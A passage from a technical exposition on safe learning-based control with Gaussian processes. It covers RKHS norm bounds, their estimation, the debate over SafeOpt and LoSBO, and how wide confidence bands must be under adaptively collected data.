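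| Values at $z_1$ and $z_2$ | Weights | Smallest norm |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.51, 0.51 | $\sqrt{2/1.95}\approx 1.0$ |
| +1, −1 | 20, −20 | $\sqrt{2/0.05}\approx 6.3$ |

The two bumps overlap almost completely. Producing +1 and −1 from them takes large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel, which makes the norm large. The pattern (+1, −1) is therefore impossible with $B=2$, whereas a band of half-width 2 around zero allows both patterns.

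The benefit appears with the first measurement. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the standard error bound for measurements without noise,

$$|f(z)-s(z)|\le\sigma_n(z)\sqrt{B^2-\|s\|_k^2},$$

where $s$ is the function of smallest norm through the data and $\sigma_n$ is the noise-free posterior standard deviation. If the agent measures exactly +1 at $z_1$, then $s(z_2)=0.95$, $\sigma_n(z_2)=0.31$ and $\|s\|_k=1$. With $B=2$, the value at $z_2$ lies between 0.41 and 1.49, when before the measurement it could have been anything from −2 to 2. Replacing the square root by $B$ gives a simpler and slightly wider interval, from 0.33 to 1.57. With noisy data the width factor needs a further term.

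The meaning of $B$ depends on the kernel. Under a narrower kernel that gives the same two pairs a similarity of 0.8, the smallest norm for (+1, −1) drops to 3.2. Under a wider one with similarity 0.99, it rises to 14.1. Changing the length scale while keeping $B$ fixed therefore changes the assumption about the pendulum.

### Which functions a kernel admits

With the linear kernel $k(z,z')=z^{\top}z'$, each function $k(\cdot,z')$ is linear, and so is every sum of them. The space therefore consists of the functions $w^{\top}z$, and the norm is the length of $w$. Gravity accelerates the pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, so a linear kernel in the angle excludes the pendulum's dynamics for any norm bound $B$. The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels allow far more functions. The Matérn parameter $\nu$ sets how many derivatives those functions must have.

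| Kernel, for one input on a bounded interval | Functions in its RKHS | Examples outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Multiples of the input | Sine, constants |
| Squared-exponential | Some of the infinitely differentiable functions | Kinks, constants other than zero |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | Functions with two square-integrable derivatives | Kinks, jumps |
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$ | Functions with one square-integrable derivative | Jumps |

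The smoothness requirement gets stricter with more inputs. In $d$ dimensions, a Matérn space requires $\nu+d/2$ derivatives, so the kernel with $\nu=3/2$ requires three for the pendulum, whose inputs are angle, speed and torque. If the pendulum can hit a rigid stop and bounce back, its speed after one step is a discontinuous function of its current state, and no continuous kernel has such a function in its space.

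For kernels that depend only on the difference $z-z'$, a formula with Fourier transforms shows how differently they treat fast wobbles. On the whole space, the squared norm is, up to a constant,

$$\int\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega,$$

so a frequency that is rare in the kernel is expensive in the norm. For one input and a length scale of 1, a wobble at frequency 5 adds about 270,000 times as much to the squared norm as an equally strong component near frequency 0 if the kernel is squared-exponential. For the Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ it adds 87 times as much. This is why Wenzel and colleagues call the squared-exponential space rather small and work with Matérn-type kernels instead.

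The squared-exponential kernel is nevertheless *universal*, meaning that functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The continuous function itself may still lie outside the RKHS. If it has a kink, for example, the norm of the approximation grows without limit as the approximation improves, so no finite $B$ is large enough for that function.

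### Functions drawn from the Gaussian process are too rough

It would be natural to expect a Gaussian process with kernel $k$ to generate functions in the RKHS of $k$. It usually does not. Hu and Simchi-Levi write every function in the RKHS as

$$f(z)=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}w_m\sqrt{\lambda_m}\,\phi_m(z),\qquad \|f\|_k^2=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}w_m^2,$$

where the $\phi_m$ are fixed functions and the $\lambda_m$ are decreasing positive numbers that both depend on the kernel. A draw from the Gaussian process has the same expansion, with independent standard normal weights $w_m$. Each weight adds 1 to the squared norm on average. The first 100 terms of a draw have a norm of about 10, the first 10,000 a norm of about 100, and the whole series has an infinite norm with probability 1. Its values stay finite because the factors $\sqrt{\lambda_m}$ shrink. The linear kernel is an exception, since its expansion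 stops after $d$ terms.

The posterior mean is smoother than the draws it averages and lies in the RKHS. But the two common assumptions about $f$, that it is a draw from a Gaussian process and that its RKHS norm is at most $B$, still contradict each other. A squared-exponential Gaussian process prior gives probability zero to the set of functions with finite norm, so no $B$ is valid for a draw from it. A proof under one assumption therefore needs a further argument to use the width factor derived under the other.

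The norm assumption covers individual functions that the Bayesian interval misses, such as the earlier example that is 0 at $z_1$ and 2 at a pair with similarity 0.8. The smallest norm of such a function is 3.33. After an exact measurement of 0 at $z_1$, the standard deviation at the other pair is 0.6, so a band with $B=3.33$ extends to $0.6\times 3.33=2$ and just reaches the true value. With $B=2$ the band ends at 1.2, almost where the Bayesian interval ended. The protection therefore depends on $B$, which the user has to supply.

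### The objection that nobody can know B

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that no one can supply a valid norm bound $B$, at least not in the situations where safety matters most. They study SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 to tune a system without trying unsafe settings. SafeOpt learns one unknown function, such as a controller's performance at each setting of its parameters, rather than the system's dynamics. It tries only settings whose performance is provably above a threshold. The safety proof relies on the same kind of confidence band, and the same bound $B$, as in model-based reinforcement learning.

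Fiedler and colleagues review the many formulas for the RKHS norm, looking for one that an engineer could use. Formulas based on finitely many function values require exact values and produce only lower bounds. Series like the one above, and the Fourier integral, show what the norm penalises, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has used them to derive an upper bound from realistic prior knowledge. An engineer may know the motor's maximum torque and the length of the rod, but neither gives a number for $B$. Much of machine learning does not need that number. Learning rates for support vector machines, for example, only require the target to be in the space. SafeOpt, however, needs $B$ to compute its band, and needs it before the first trial, because a tuning phase would already have to be safe.

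Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, make the same point for control engineers, writing that established engineering knowledge does not currently give a reliable bound on the norm. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative an open problem. New theorems still assume a known bound. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes one for every coordinate of the dynamics, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes a known bound $B$ for its unknown function.

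Implementations often ignore $B$ and fix the width factor at 2, 3 or 4. To test this, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 under a squared-exponential kernel. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the band with factor 2 contained the function everywhere. The band failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failures were concentrated on some of the functions.

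They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions, with the fixed factor and with the theoretical factor ($\delta=0.01$) for three values of $B$. They measured performance as how far the value at the recommended setting exceeds the safety threshold, divided by how far the best possible value exceeds it.

| Width factor | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
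|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| From $B=2.5$ | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| From $B=10$, the true norm | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| From $B=20$ | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With $B=2.5$, which is four times too small, violations occurred in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, compared with the 100 permitted at the chosen $\delta$. The average rate over all functions was 0.86 percent, below the permitted 1 percent, so a designer who tested $B=2.5$ on these functions and looked only at the average would have concluded that it was safe.

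Choosing a very large $B$ does not solve the problem. With $B$ set to the true norm, almost a third of the runs never got started, because of the worst-case band itself. Setting $B$ to twice the true norm more than doubled that share. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can tell what "very large" would be for a given system, because there is no familiar quantity to compare $B$ with.

### Estimating the norm from data

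The agent cannot learn a valid $B$ from finite data alone, because the data give only a lower bound on the norm of $f$. The smallest-norm function through the measurements can be computed exactly, and its norm is at most that of $f$, but the data do not constrain $f$ between the measured points. In the two-point example, measuring +1 at $z_1$ gives a lower bound of 1, and then measuring −1 at $z_2$ raises it to 6.3. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* describes multiplying the lower bound by a safety factor as common practice. Here, a factor of 2 applied after the first measurement would have given $B = 2$, less than a third of the lower bound after the second.

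To get an upper bound with a statistical guarantee, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements, averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, it required $B$ to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions.

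That expected norm depends heavily on how the designer generates the functions. In the example, each function was a sum of 100 bumps, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 except for the few set to fit the data. Such weights have variance 1/3, so without any data the expected squared norm would be about 33 and the norm about 5.8. The bound of 5.71 after five measurements therefore comes mostly from the designer's choices. The PACSBO paper acknowledges that one can construct functions that violate the assumption, especially with a large true norm, few measurements and a narrow range of weights. It proves the guarantee for the norm and leaves the safety of the full algorithm to later work.

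*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety proof. The algorithm generates 1,000 random functions and sorts them by norm. If the norm of $f$ comes from the same distribution as theirs, it is unlikely to be among the largest, so the algorithm can discard roughly the top 80 and use the next norm as $B$. With the paper's settings, this $B$ is large enough with probability 0.9, with 99 percent confidence over the random sample. Combined with $\delta=0.01$, the probability that every trial is safe is at least $0.9\times0.99\approx0.89$.

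In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice. This is well within the guarantee, but the test was mild. The true norms were between 1 and 10, while a sum of 500 bumps with the paper's range of weights has a typical norm of about 13 before it is fitted to any data. The test therefore provides little evidence about functions rougher than the random ones. The experiments on control tasks are stronger evidence, since nobody chose those functions to match the method. The algorithm improved policies on six simulated tasks, from a cart-pole to a four-legged robot, and tuned the controller of a real rotating pendulum for 30 trials, all without a violation. In the simulations, SafeOpt frequently violated the limit when the guessed norm was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when it was large.

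Part of the improvement comes from using a separate norm for each small region around the data. A function can be smooth where the agent operates and rough elsewhere, for instance where a controller becomes unstable. A global $B$ has to be large enough for the roughest part.

The authors concede that their key assumption makes the setting essentially Bayesian, because $f$ is a fixed function and treating its norm as another random draw imposes a prior on $f$. That prior differs from the Gaussian process prior because finite sums of kernel functions always have a finite norm. Still, the 0.89 is an average over functions like the randomly drawn ones.

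In 2026, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, who include the main critic and the main proponent of norm estimation, proposed a way to estimate the norm together. They measure a function $f$ on finer and finer grids and track the norm of the interpolant. If $f$ is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap between the interpolant's squared norm and that of $f$ shrinks like a power of the grid spacing, so one can estimate the norm of $f$ by extrapolating to zero spacing. For example, if the squared norm were 3, 3.5 and 3.75 as the spacing halved twice, the second increase would be half the first, so the limit would be 4 and the estimated norm 2. A proof supports the extrapolation for Matérn-type kernels, but a finite set of grids cannot confirm that the spacing is already small enough for the power law to hold.

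The method needs exact measurements at evenly spread points, all of which must be safe to try. This suits someone who wants to replace a slow, known controller with a fast approximation. The pendulum agent has noisy data and must not sample near 6 radians per second. It could apply the method to a simulator, but that would give the simulator's norm, and the agent needs the norm of $f^*$, or of the difference between $f^*$ and the simulator if it subtracts the simulator's predictions.

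### Safety from a Lipschitz constant instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to drop $B$ from the safety check altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), assumes that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that the noise never exceeds $E$. If a trial at $x$ gave the measurement $y$, then $f(x)\ge y-E$, and at any other setting $x'$

$$f(x')\ \ge\ y-E-L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

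The algorithm may try $x'$ if the right-hand side is at least the safety threshold. The safety guarantee is deterministic. The algorithm uses the Gaussian process only to choose which of the safe settings to try next, so a wrong kernel or width factor can waste trials but cannot cause a violation.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, got stuck at the start in 0.018 percent of runs and reached 90.90 percent of the best performance, more than SafeOpt with any $B$. The experimenters computed $L$ from the true function and added 10 percent. They gave SafeOpt the same $L$ along with the true norm, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how LoSBO performs when $L$ is a guess. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object that $L$ and $E$ are also unknown in practice, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm.

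They are right about estimation from data, but $L$ can often be calculated from physics. For a weight on a one-metre rod, each radian of angle changes gravity's contribution to the angular acceleration by at most 9.81 radians per second squared, and so changes its contribution to the angular velocity over a 0.05-second step by at most 0.49 radians per second. This calculation doesn't require knowing the mass, and nobody has a comparable one for $B$.

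LoSBO has two limitations for the pendulum task. Its deterministic guarantee does not cover Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit $E$. It also has no theorem about exploration. The proof that SafeOpt finds the best safely reachable setting does not apply to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they saw none. Bounding the number of episodes requires a theorem of this kind, which is one reason the reinforcement-learning literature has kept $B$.

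### When the kernel is wrong

A bound $B$ that is correct for one kernel need not be correct for another. In another experiment, Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the true norm but a Matérn kernel with a length scale four times too large, and violations returned. The paper reports violations in 12.57 percent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function cannot have a lower violation rate than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1 percent. Using a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions, with the right length scale, made almost no visible difference to performance. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel family.

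A function in the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel is also in the RKHS of every such kernel with a shorter length scale, but the converse can fail, so $f$ may have no finite norm if the chosen length scale is too large. Fiedler and colleagues call the assumption that $f$ lies in the space stringent and delicate in the 2024 paper, but "in most cases a harmless assumption" in the 2025 one. Given their own length-scale experiment, the earlier description seems better for anyone choosing a kernel from little data.

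Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, deal with an unknown length scale by using a range of values. They put a prior on the length scales, compute which values remain probable given the data, and choose limits $\vartheta'$ and $\vartheta''$ that contain the true ones with high probability. The band then uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scales $\vartheta'$, which is usually the largest, and multiplies it by

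$$\gamma\Big(\beta+\frac{2\|y\|}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\prod_i \vartheta''_i/\vartheta'_i},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest factor that any length scale in the range would need and $y$ contains the measurements.

This factor can be very large. If each of the pendulum's three inputs has a length scale between 0.5 and 2, then $\gamma=8$. With 100 measurements of size 0.5 and $\sigma=0.1$, the term $2\|y\|/\sigma$ is 100, and the band extends more than 800 standard deviations from the mean. Capone and colleagues consider the theoretical value impractical and set the scaling parameter to 2 in their experiments, which therefore test the choice of length scales and not the theorem.

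The choice does reduce the share of test measurements that fall outside the band. On robot arm data with 21 inputs and 10,000 training points, the share fell from 97 percent with an ordinary Gaussian process to 1 percent. On Boston house prices with 450 training points, it fell only from 48 to 35 percent, which is too high for the band to be usefully calibrated, even allowing for noise in the test data.

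The method also does not resolve the question of $B$. It assumes that $f$ is a draw from a Gaussian process, and its authors see no direct analogue for a fixed function with a bounded norm. They regard this as a reason to prefer the Bayesian view. For safety, that view also has a drawback, because the resulting probability is again an average over functions that are likely under the prior.

A different approach keeps the norm bound but allows $f$ to lie slightly outside the space. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, assume that some function with norm at most $B$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere. With $n$ measurements, their width factor grows by

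$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n}/\sigma,$$

if the regression uses $\sigma^2$ as its noise variance. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\sigma=0.1$ and 50 episodes of 50 steps, this adds 5 to the factor. At a pair that the agent has measured $n$ times, $\sigma_n$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the band widens by only about $\varepsilon$. At a pair unlike anything in the data, where $\sigma_n=1$, it widens by 5 radians per second. A tiny error in the model class can thus have a large effect exactly where the agent has not been.

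Maran and Szepesvári reduce the effect of misspecification by splitting the input space into regions with separate models, so that each model has few measurements. Their result concerns regret, the total reward lost by not having made the best choice from the start. Earlier work bounded the regret due to misspecification by $\sqrt{\gamma_n}\,n\varepsilon$, where the maximum information gain $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can give about $f$. For Matérn kernels and others with similar properties, the new bound is $n\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Their problem has no safety limit, and the algorithm needs both $\varepsilon$ and $B$ as inputs. With a universal kernel and a continuous $f$, valid combinations of the two always exist, since a larger $B$ allows a smaller $\varepsilon$, but the designer has to pick one without having seen $f$.

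## How wide the confidence band must be

Suppose the kernel suits the system and $B$ really is a bound on the norm, which the designer usually has to take on trust. The band around the posterior mean then contains $f^*$ at every state-action pair and after every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if its width factor is

$$\beta_n(\delta)=B+\sqrt{2\gamma_{nT}+2\ln(d_s/\delta)}.$$

Here $d_s$ is the number of state coordinates, and $\gamma_{nT}$ is the maximum information gain, the most information that $nT$ measurements from $n$ episodes could give about one coordinate of $f^*$. The formula assumes that the noise has the standard deviation $\sigma$ used in the regression. A cart-pole has $d_s=4$, for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. With $B=2$, $\gamma_{nT}=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives a factor of about 9, whereas an ordinary 95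 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations.

### Bias and noise

As before, let $f$ be one coordinate of $f^*$. The posterior mean at a pair $z$ is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\mu_n(z)=\sum_i q_i y_i$, with weights $q=(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_n(z)$. Each measurement is a true value plus noise, $y_i=f(z_i)+w_i$, so the error has two parts:

$$f(z)-\mu_n(z)=\Big[f(z)-\sum_i q_i f(z_i)\Big]-\sum_i q_i w_i .$$

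The bracket is the bias. It arises because the model infers $f(z)$ from values at other pairs and pulls its estimate towards zero. By the reproducing property, the bias is the inner product of $f$ with $k(\cdot,z)-\sum_i q_i k(\cdot,z_i)$, so it is at most $B$ times the norm of that function. Inserting the weights into the formula for the posterior variance gives

$$\sigma_n^2(z)=\Big\|k(\cdot,z)-\sum_i q_i k(\cdot,z_i)\Big\|_k^2+\sigma^2\sum_i q_i^2 .$$

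The first term is the squared norm that limits the bias, so the bias is at most $B\sigma_n(z)$, which explains the $B$ in the width factor. The second term is the variance that the noise part would have if all the pairs had been fixed in advance.

In the example with a single measurement at $z_1$, noise accounts for 0.0098 of the variance of 0.0099 at $z_1$, but only 0.006 of the variance of 0.366 at the pair with similarity 0.8. With $B=2$, the bias at that second pair can reach 1.20, while the noise part has a standard deviation of 0.08.

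If the pairs were fixed in advance, the noise part would be Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most $\sigma_n(z)$, and $B+1.96$ would be a valid factor for any one pair. *Open Problem* (Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi, 2021) gives the slightly larger factor $B+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$, which also covers non-Gaussian noise with equally light tails. For smooth functions, extending this factor to all pairs adds only a term inside the root that grows logarithmically with the number of measurements.

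### Data that depend on earlier noise

A learning agent uses the data it has collected to choose its next action. Suppose the pendulum's motor is disconnected without the agent knowing, so torque has no effect. The agent starts the pendulum twice from the same angle and speed. In the first trial it applies no torque, and noise makes the speed rise by 0.1 more than it would have otherwise. The agent compensates in the second trial with a torque of −0.1. The noise in that trial has mean zero, so on average the speed rises by 0.1 less than in the first.

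Between these two trials, the torque fell by 0.1 and the change in speed also fell by 0.1, so a regression gives the motor an apparent strength of 1. If the first noise had been −0.1, the torque and the change in speed would both have risen, and the apparent strength would again have been 1. The estimate is wrong because the agent's choice of torque for the second trial depended on the noise in the first, even though neither measurement is biased.

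More data does not necessarily correct this. Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, simulated a similar rule with 100,000 measurements per run. The model had an unknown constant and slope, both truly zero, and each new input cancelled the current estimate of the constant. Over 1,000 runs, the estimated slope clustered around 1.

Data of this kind are unavoidable in control. The noisy outcome of one step is the state at the next, so even an agent with a fixed policy visits state-action pairs that depend on earlier noise. A feedback controller is also designed to push against disturbances, much like the agent with the disconnected motor.

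The band also has to hold after every episode, which a textbook confidence interval does not guarantee. If a statistician measures a constant ten times and recomputes a 95 percent interval after each measurement, there is about a 19 percent chance that at least one of the intervals will not contain the constant.

### Bounding the noise for all pairs and episodes

The *self-normalised martingale inequality* handles both problems. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved it for linear models in 2011, and Chowdhury and Gopalan extended it to kernels in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017). In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu call that extension perhaps the best-known result of its type in infinite-dimensional spaces.

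The proof starts by separating the pair $z$ from the noise. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big|\sum_i q_i w_i\Big|\le R_n\,\sigma_n(z),\qquad R_n^2=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,w^{\top}K_n(K_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}w,$$

where $w$ is the vector of all noise values so far. Since $R_n$ does not contain $z$, a bound on this one number covers infinitely many pairs at once, which a union bound over pairs could not do. The name "self-normalised" refers to the matrix in $R_n$, which scales the noise by a quantity computed from the same data.

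The remaining task is to bound $R_n$ when the agent chooses its pairs as it goes. Imagine a gambler who bets on the noise. The gambler picks a function $g$, starts with a capital of 1, and multiplies it after each measurement by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_i\,g(z_i)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{g(z_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For Gaussian noise, this factor has expected value 1 for any $z_i$ the agent chose before the noise $w_i$ occurred, even if the choice depended on everything the agent had seen so far. The game is therefore fair, so a starting capital of 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. Because this bound covers the whole game, the result holds after all episodes.

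No single $g$ gives a good bound, so the gambler divides the initial capital among all functions, in proportion to their probability under a Gaussian process with kernel $k$. The total capital is then

$$\frac{\exp(R_n^2/2)}{\sqrt{\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K_n)}} .$$

This game is also fair. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the capital stays below $1/\delta$ forever, and taking logarithms gives

$$R_n^2\le\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K_n)+2\ln(1/\delta)\quad\text{for all } n.$$

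The Gaussian process serves here only to spread weight over candidate functions. Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that $f$ is a fixed function and that the noise need not be Gaussian.

Giving each coordinate a failure probability of $\delta/d_s$ and adding the bias produces the width factor

$$B+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K_n)+2\ln(d_s/\delta)} .$$

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses this version, taken from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis. The agent can calculate every term except $B$ from its own data. Replacing the log-determinant with its largest possible value, $2\gamma_{nT}$, gives the formula at the start. Lattimore calls that replacement naive, and it is unnecessary when running the algorithm, but a theorem about the number of episodes requires it because the theorem must hold before there are any data.

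Variants of the formula differ little in practice. Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof adds 1 to $\gamma$, as do Vignola and colleagues, which changes the factor for the cart-pole from 9.0 to 9.1. The earlier bound that Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2009 is much looser. Its factor after $m$ measurements is $\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma\ln^3(m/\delta)}$, which is about 3,300 with 2,500 measurements and the same $\delta/4$ for each coordinate.

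Assuming the wrong noise level matters more. If the true noise has standard deviation $R$ and the regression assumes $\sigma$, the designer has to multiply the root, which is the noise part of the factor, by $R/\sigma$. A designer who assumes half the true standard deviation therefore has to double the root.

### The maximum information gain

The maximum information gain after $m$ measurements is

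$$\gamma_m=\max_{z_1,\dots,z_m}\ \tfrac12\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K),$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix of the chosen pairs. Under the Gaussian-process model, the expression after the maximum is the mutual information between the measurements and $f$, that is, how much the measurements reduce the uncertainty about $f$. Chowdhury and Gopalan split it into contributions from single measurements:

$$\tfrac12\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{i-1}^2(z_i)}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

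where $\sigma_{i-1}(z_i)$ is the posterior standard deviation at $z_i$ just before measurement $i$. A measurement adds a lot where the model was uncertain and little where it was not. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the first measurement at $z_1$ adds 2.31 and the second at the same pair adds 0.34. The difference builds up over a hundred measurements. The factors below are for the cart-pole with the log-determinant version.

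| Where the agent takes 100 measurements | Information | Width factor |
|---|---|---|
| All at one pair | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| At 100 pairs with no similarity to each other | 231 | 23.7 |

So $\gamma_m$ depends on how many unrelated features of $f$ there are to learn. These features are the functions $\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,\phi_j$ in the expansion of $f$. With $m$ measurements, the agent can distinguish feature $j$ from noise roughly when $m\lambda_j$ exceeds $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma_m$ is about the number of such features, up to logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel with $d_z$ inputs, $\lambda_j$ shrinks like $j^{-(2\nu+d_z)/d_z}$, so the number of distinguishable features grows like $m^{d_z/(2\nu+d_z)}$. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\lambda_j$ shrinks much faster.

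| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_m$ | For the pendulum's three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d_z\ln m$ | $3\ln m$ |
| Squared-exponential | $(\ln m)^{d_z+1}$ | $(\ln m)^4$ |
| Matérn | about $m^{d_z/(2\nu+d_z)}$ | about $m^{1/2}$ for $\nu=3/2$ |

Hu and Simchi-Levi quote the Matérn rate from work published in 2021. Chowdhury and Gopalan used an older, looser rate, which would be $m^{0.8}$ for the pendulum.

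$\gamma$ can grow quite fast over realistic amounts of data, even at the squared-exponential kernel's polylogarithmic rate. If the agent goes from 50 episodes to 5,000, with 50 steps in each, the squared-exponential rate $(\ln m)^4$ increases by a factor of 6.4 and the Matérn rate $m^{1/2}$ by a factor of 10. Starting from $\gamma=20$, the width factor would rise from 9 to about 18 with the squared-exponential kernel and about 22 with the Matérn kernel.

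The band still shrinks where the agent keeps measuring, but more slowly than it would if $\beta_n$ were constant. After $m$ measurements at one pair, $\sigma_n$ at that pair is about $\sigma/\sqrt m$. If the designer uses $\gamma_m$ and the Matérn kernel from the table, $\beta_n$ grows like $m^{1/4}$, so the band shrinks like $m^{-1/4}$. Halving its width then takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

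### What makes up the factor of nine

The number for the cart-pole is

$$2+\sqrt{2\cdot 20+2\ln(4/0.05)}=2+\sqrt{40+8.8}\approx 9.0 .$$

| What the interval covers | Width factor |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise at one pair, fixed data | 1.96 |
| Noise and bias at one pair, fixed data | 4.7 |
| The same in all four coordinates | 5.2 |
| All pairs and episodes, data chosen along the way | 9.0 |

Requiring more confidence widens the band only slightly. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the factor only to 9.5, and a robot with 30 coordinates instead of four would need 9.3. The factor depends mostly on the information gain, for which 20 is a modest value. With $\sigma=0.1$, a linear kernel with three inputs and $k(z,z)\le 1$ reaches an information gain of 17 after 2,500 measurements, and more flexible kernels have larger gains.

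Such a wide band is often wider than the one the agent has before collecting any data. Before the first episode, the norm bound alone confines $f$ to ±2. The band with factor 9 is narrower than that only where $\sigma_n$ is below 0.22. After a single measurement with $\sigma=0.1$, this holds only for state-action pairs whose similarity to the measured pair is at least 0.98. An agent that uses the theoretical factor should therefore intersect its bands with the initial one.

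### Could the band be narrower?

Without the term $2\gamma$, the factor for the cart-pole would be 5.0 and would not grow with the number of episodes. In 2021, Vakili and colleagues posed whether the term is necessary as an open problem. They expected that a term of order $d_z\ln n$, up to further logarithms, could replace $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ for $n$ adaptively chosen measurements. They were mainly interested in regret, because the standard regret bound for a popular optimisation algorithm is proportional to the width factor.

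Lattimore proved a contrasting result for a version in which measurements arrive continuously instead of one by one, and the slope is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the slope is 1, the other coefficients are random. The adaptive input always cancels the current estimate of what those coefficients contribute. The data then leave the probability of each slope at exactly one half, however long the experiment lasts, so no estimator of the slope can do better than to answer ½.

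This error matches the self-normalised bound up to constants in suitable cases, when measured in the standard deviations computed by the regression. Lattimore also gave a kernel for which the squared error of the usual regression estimate grows like $\sqrt n$, as fast as the information gain up to logarithmic factors. The proof does not cover separate measurements, although simulations suggested that the result holds for them too.

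Hu and Simchi-Levi supplied the missing proof in November 2026. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in $a$ and a periodic kernel in $b$. For the pendulum, $a$ could be the torque and $b$ the angle. The true function is $-Ba$, so the angle has no effect, but the model allows for one.

The experiment cycles through the same equally spaced angles 20 times, in the same order. At each visit, the torque is set to oppose a weighted sum of the earlier noise, which can be calculated because the true function is known. This repeats the disconnected motor example at many angles. At every angle, the model must estimate how much of the measured change comes from the angle and how much from the torque, and the earlier noise biases that estimate in the same direction each time.

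The torques are small, which keeps them within their limits but makes the error larger. If the experiment applies a torque of only −0.01 in response to a noise of 0.1, the apparent strength is 10 instead of 1. The false evidence adds up over the patterns in $b$ that the data can distinguish, and their number grows at the same rate as $\gamma_n$.

When $n$ is large enough, the error at one point chosen in advance is at least a constant times $B+\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ posterior standard deviations, with probability at least 6/11. A narrower band would therefore miss the function in more than half of all runs. Together with the upper bound, this shows that for this kernel the smallest valid factor is of the order of

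$$B+\sqrt{\gamma_n+\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The theorem determines the growth rate but is little help in choosing a factor in practice. Its proof applies only when $\gamma$ is at least about 9,700. At that value, with $B=2$, it rules out factors below 1.7, while the formula gives at least 141. For a cart-pole, the theorem neither justifies replacing 9 with 5 nor shows that 5 is too small.

The result is also a worst case over kernels and ways of collecting data. Hu and Simchi-Levi need the linear part of their kernel to create the false slope. They leave open whether a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel alone, the kinds that safe-learning algorithms mostly use, has the same problem. These algorithms also don't choose data to make their own models inaccurate, so a proof for a specific algorithm could still justify a narrower band.

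Optimisation algorithms can avoid the problem by collecting data in batches and fixing all the inputs of a batch before seeing any of its outcomes. The narrower interval for fixed data then applies within the batch. Vakili and colleagues list several algorithms that achieve better regret bounds in this way. An agent that learns dynamics cannot easily do the same, because it chooses its policy but not the states it will reach. Only the first step of each episode, from a starting state set in advance, has an input that earlier noise cannot affect.

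### Assuming a Gaussian-process prior instead

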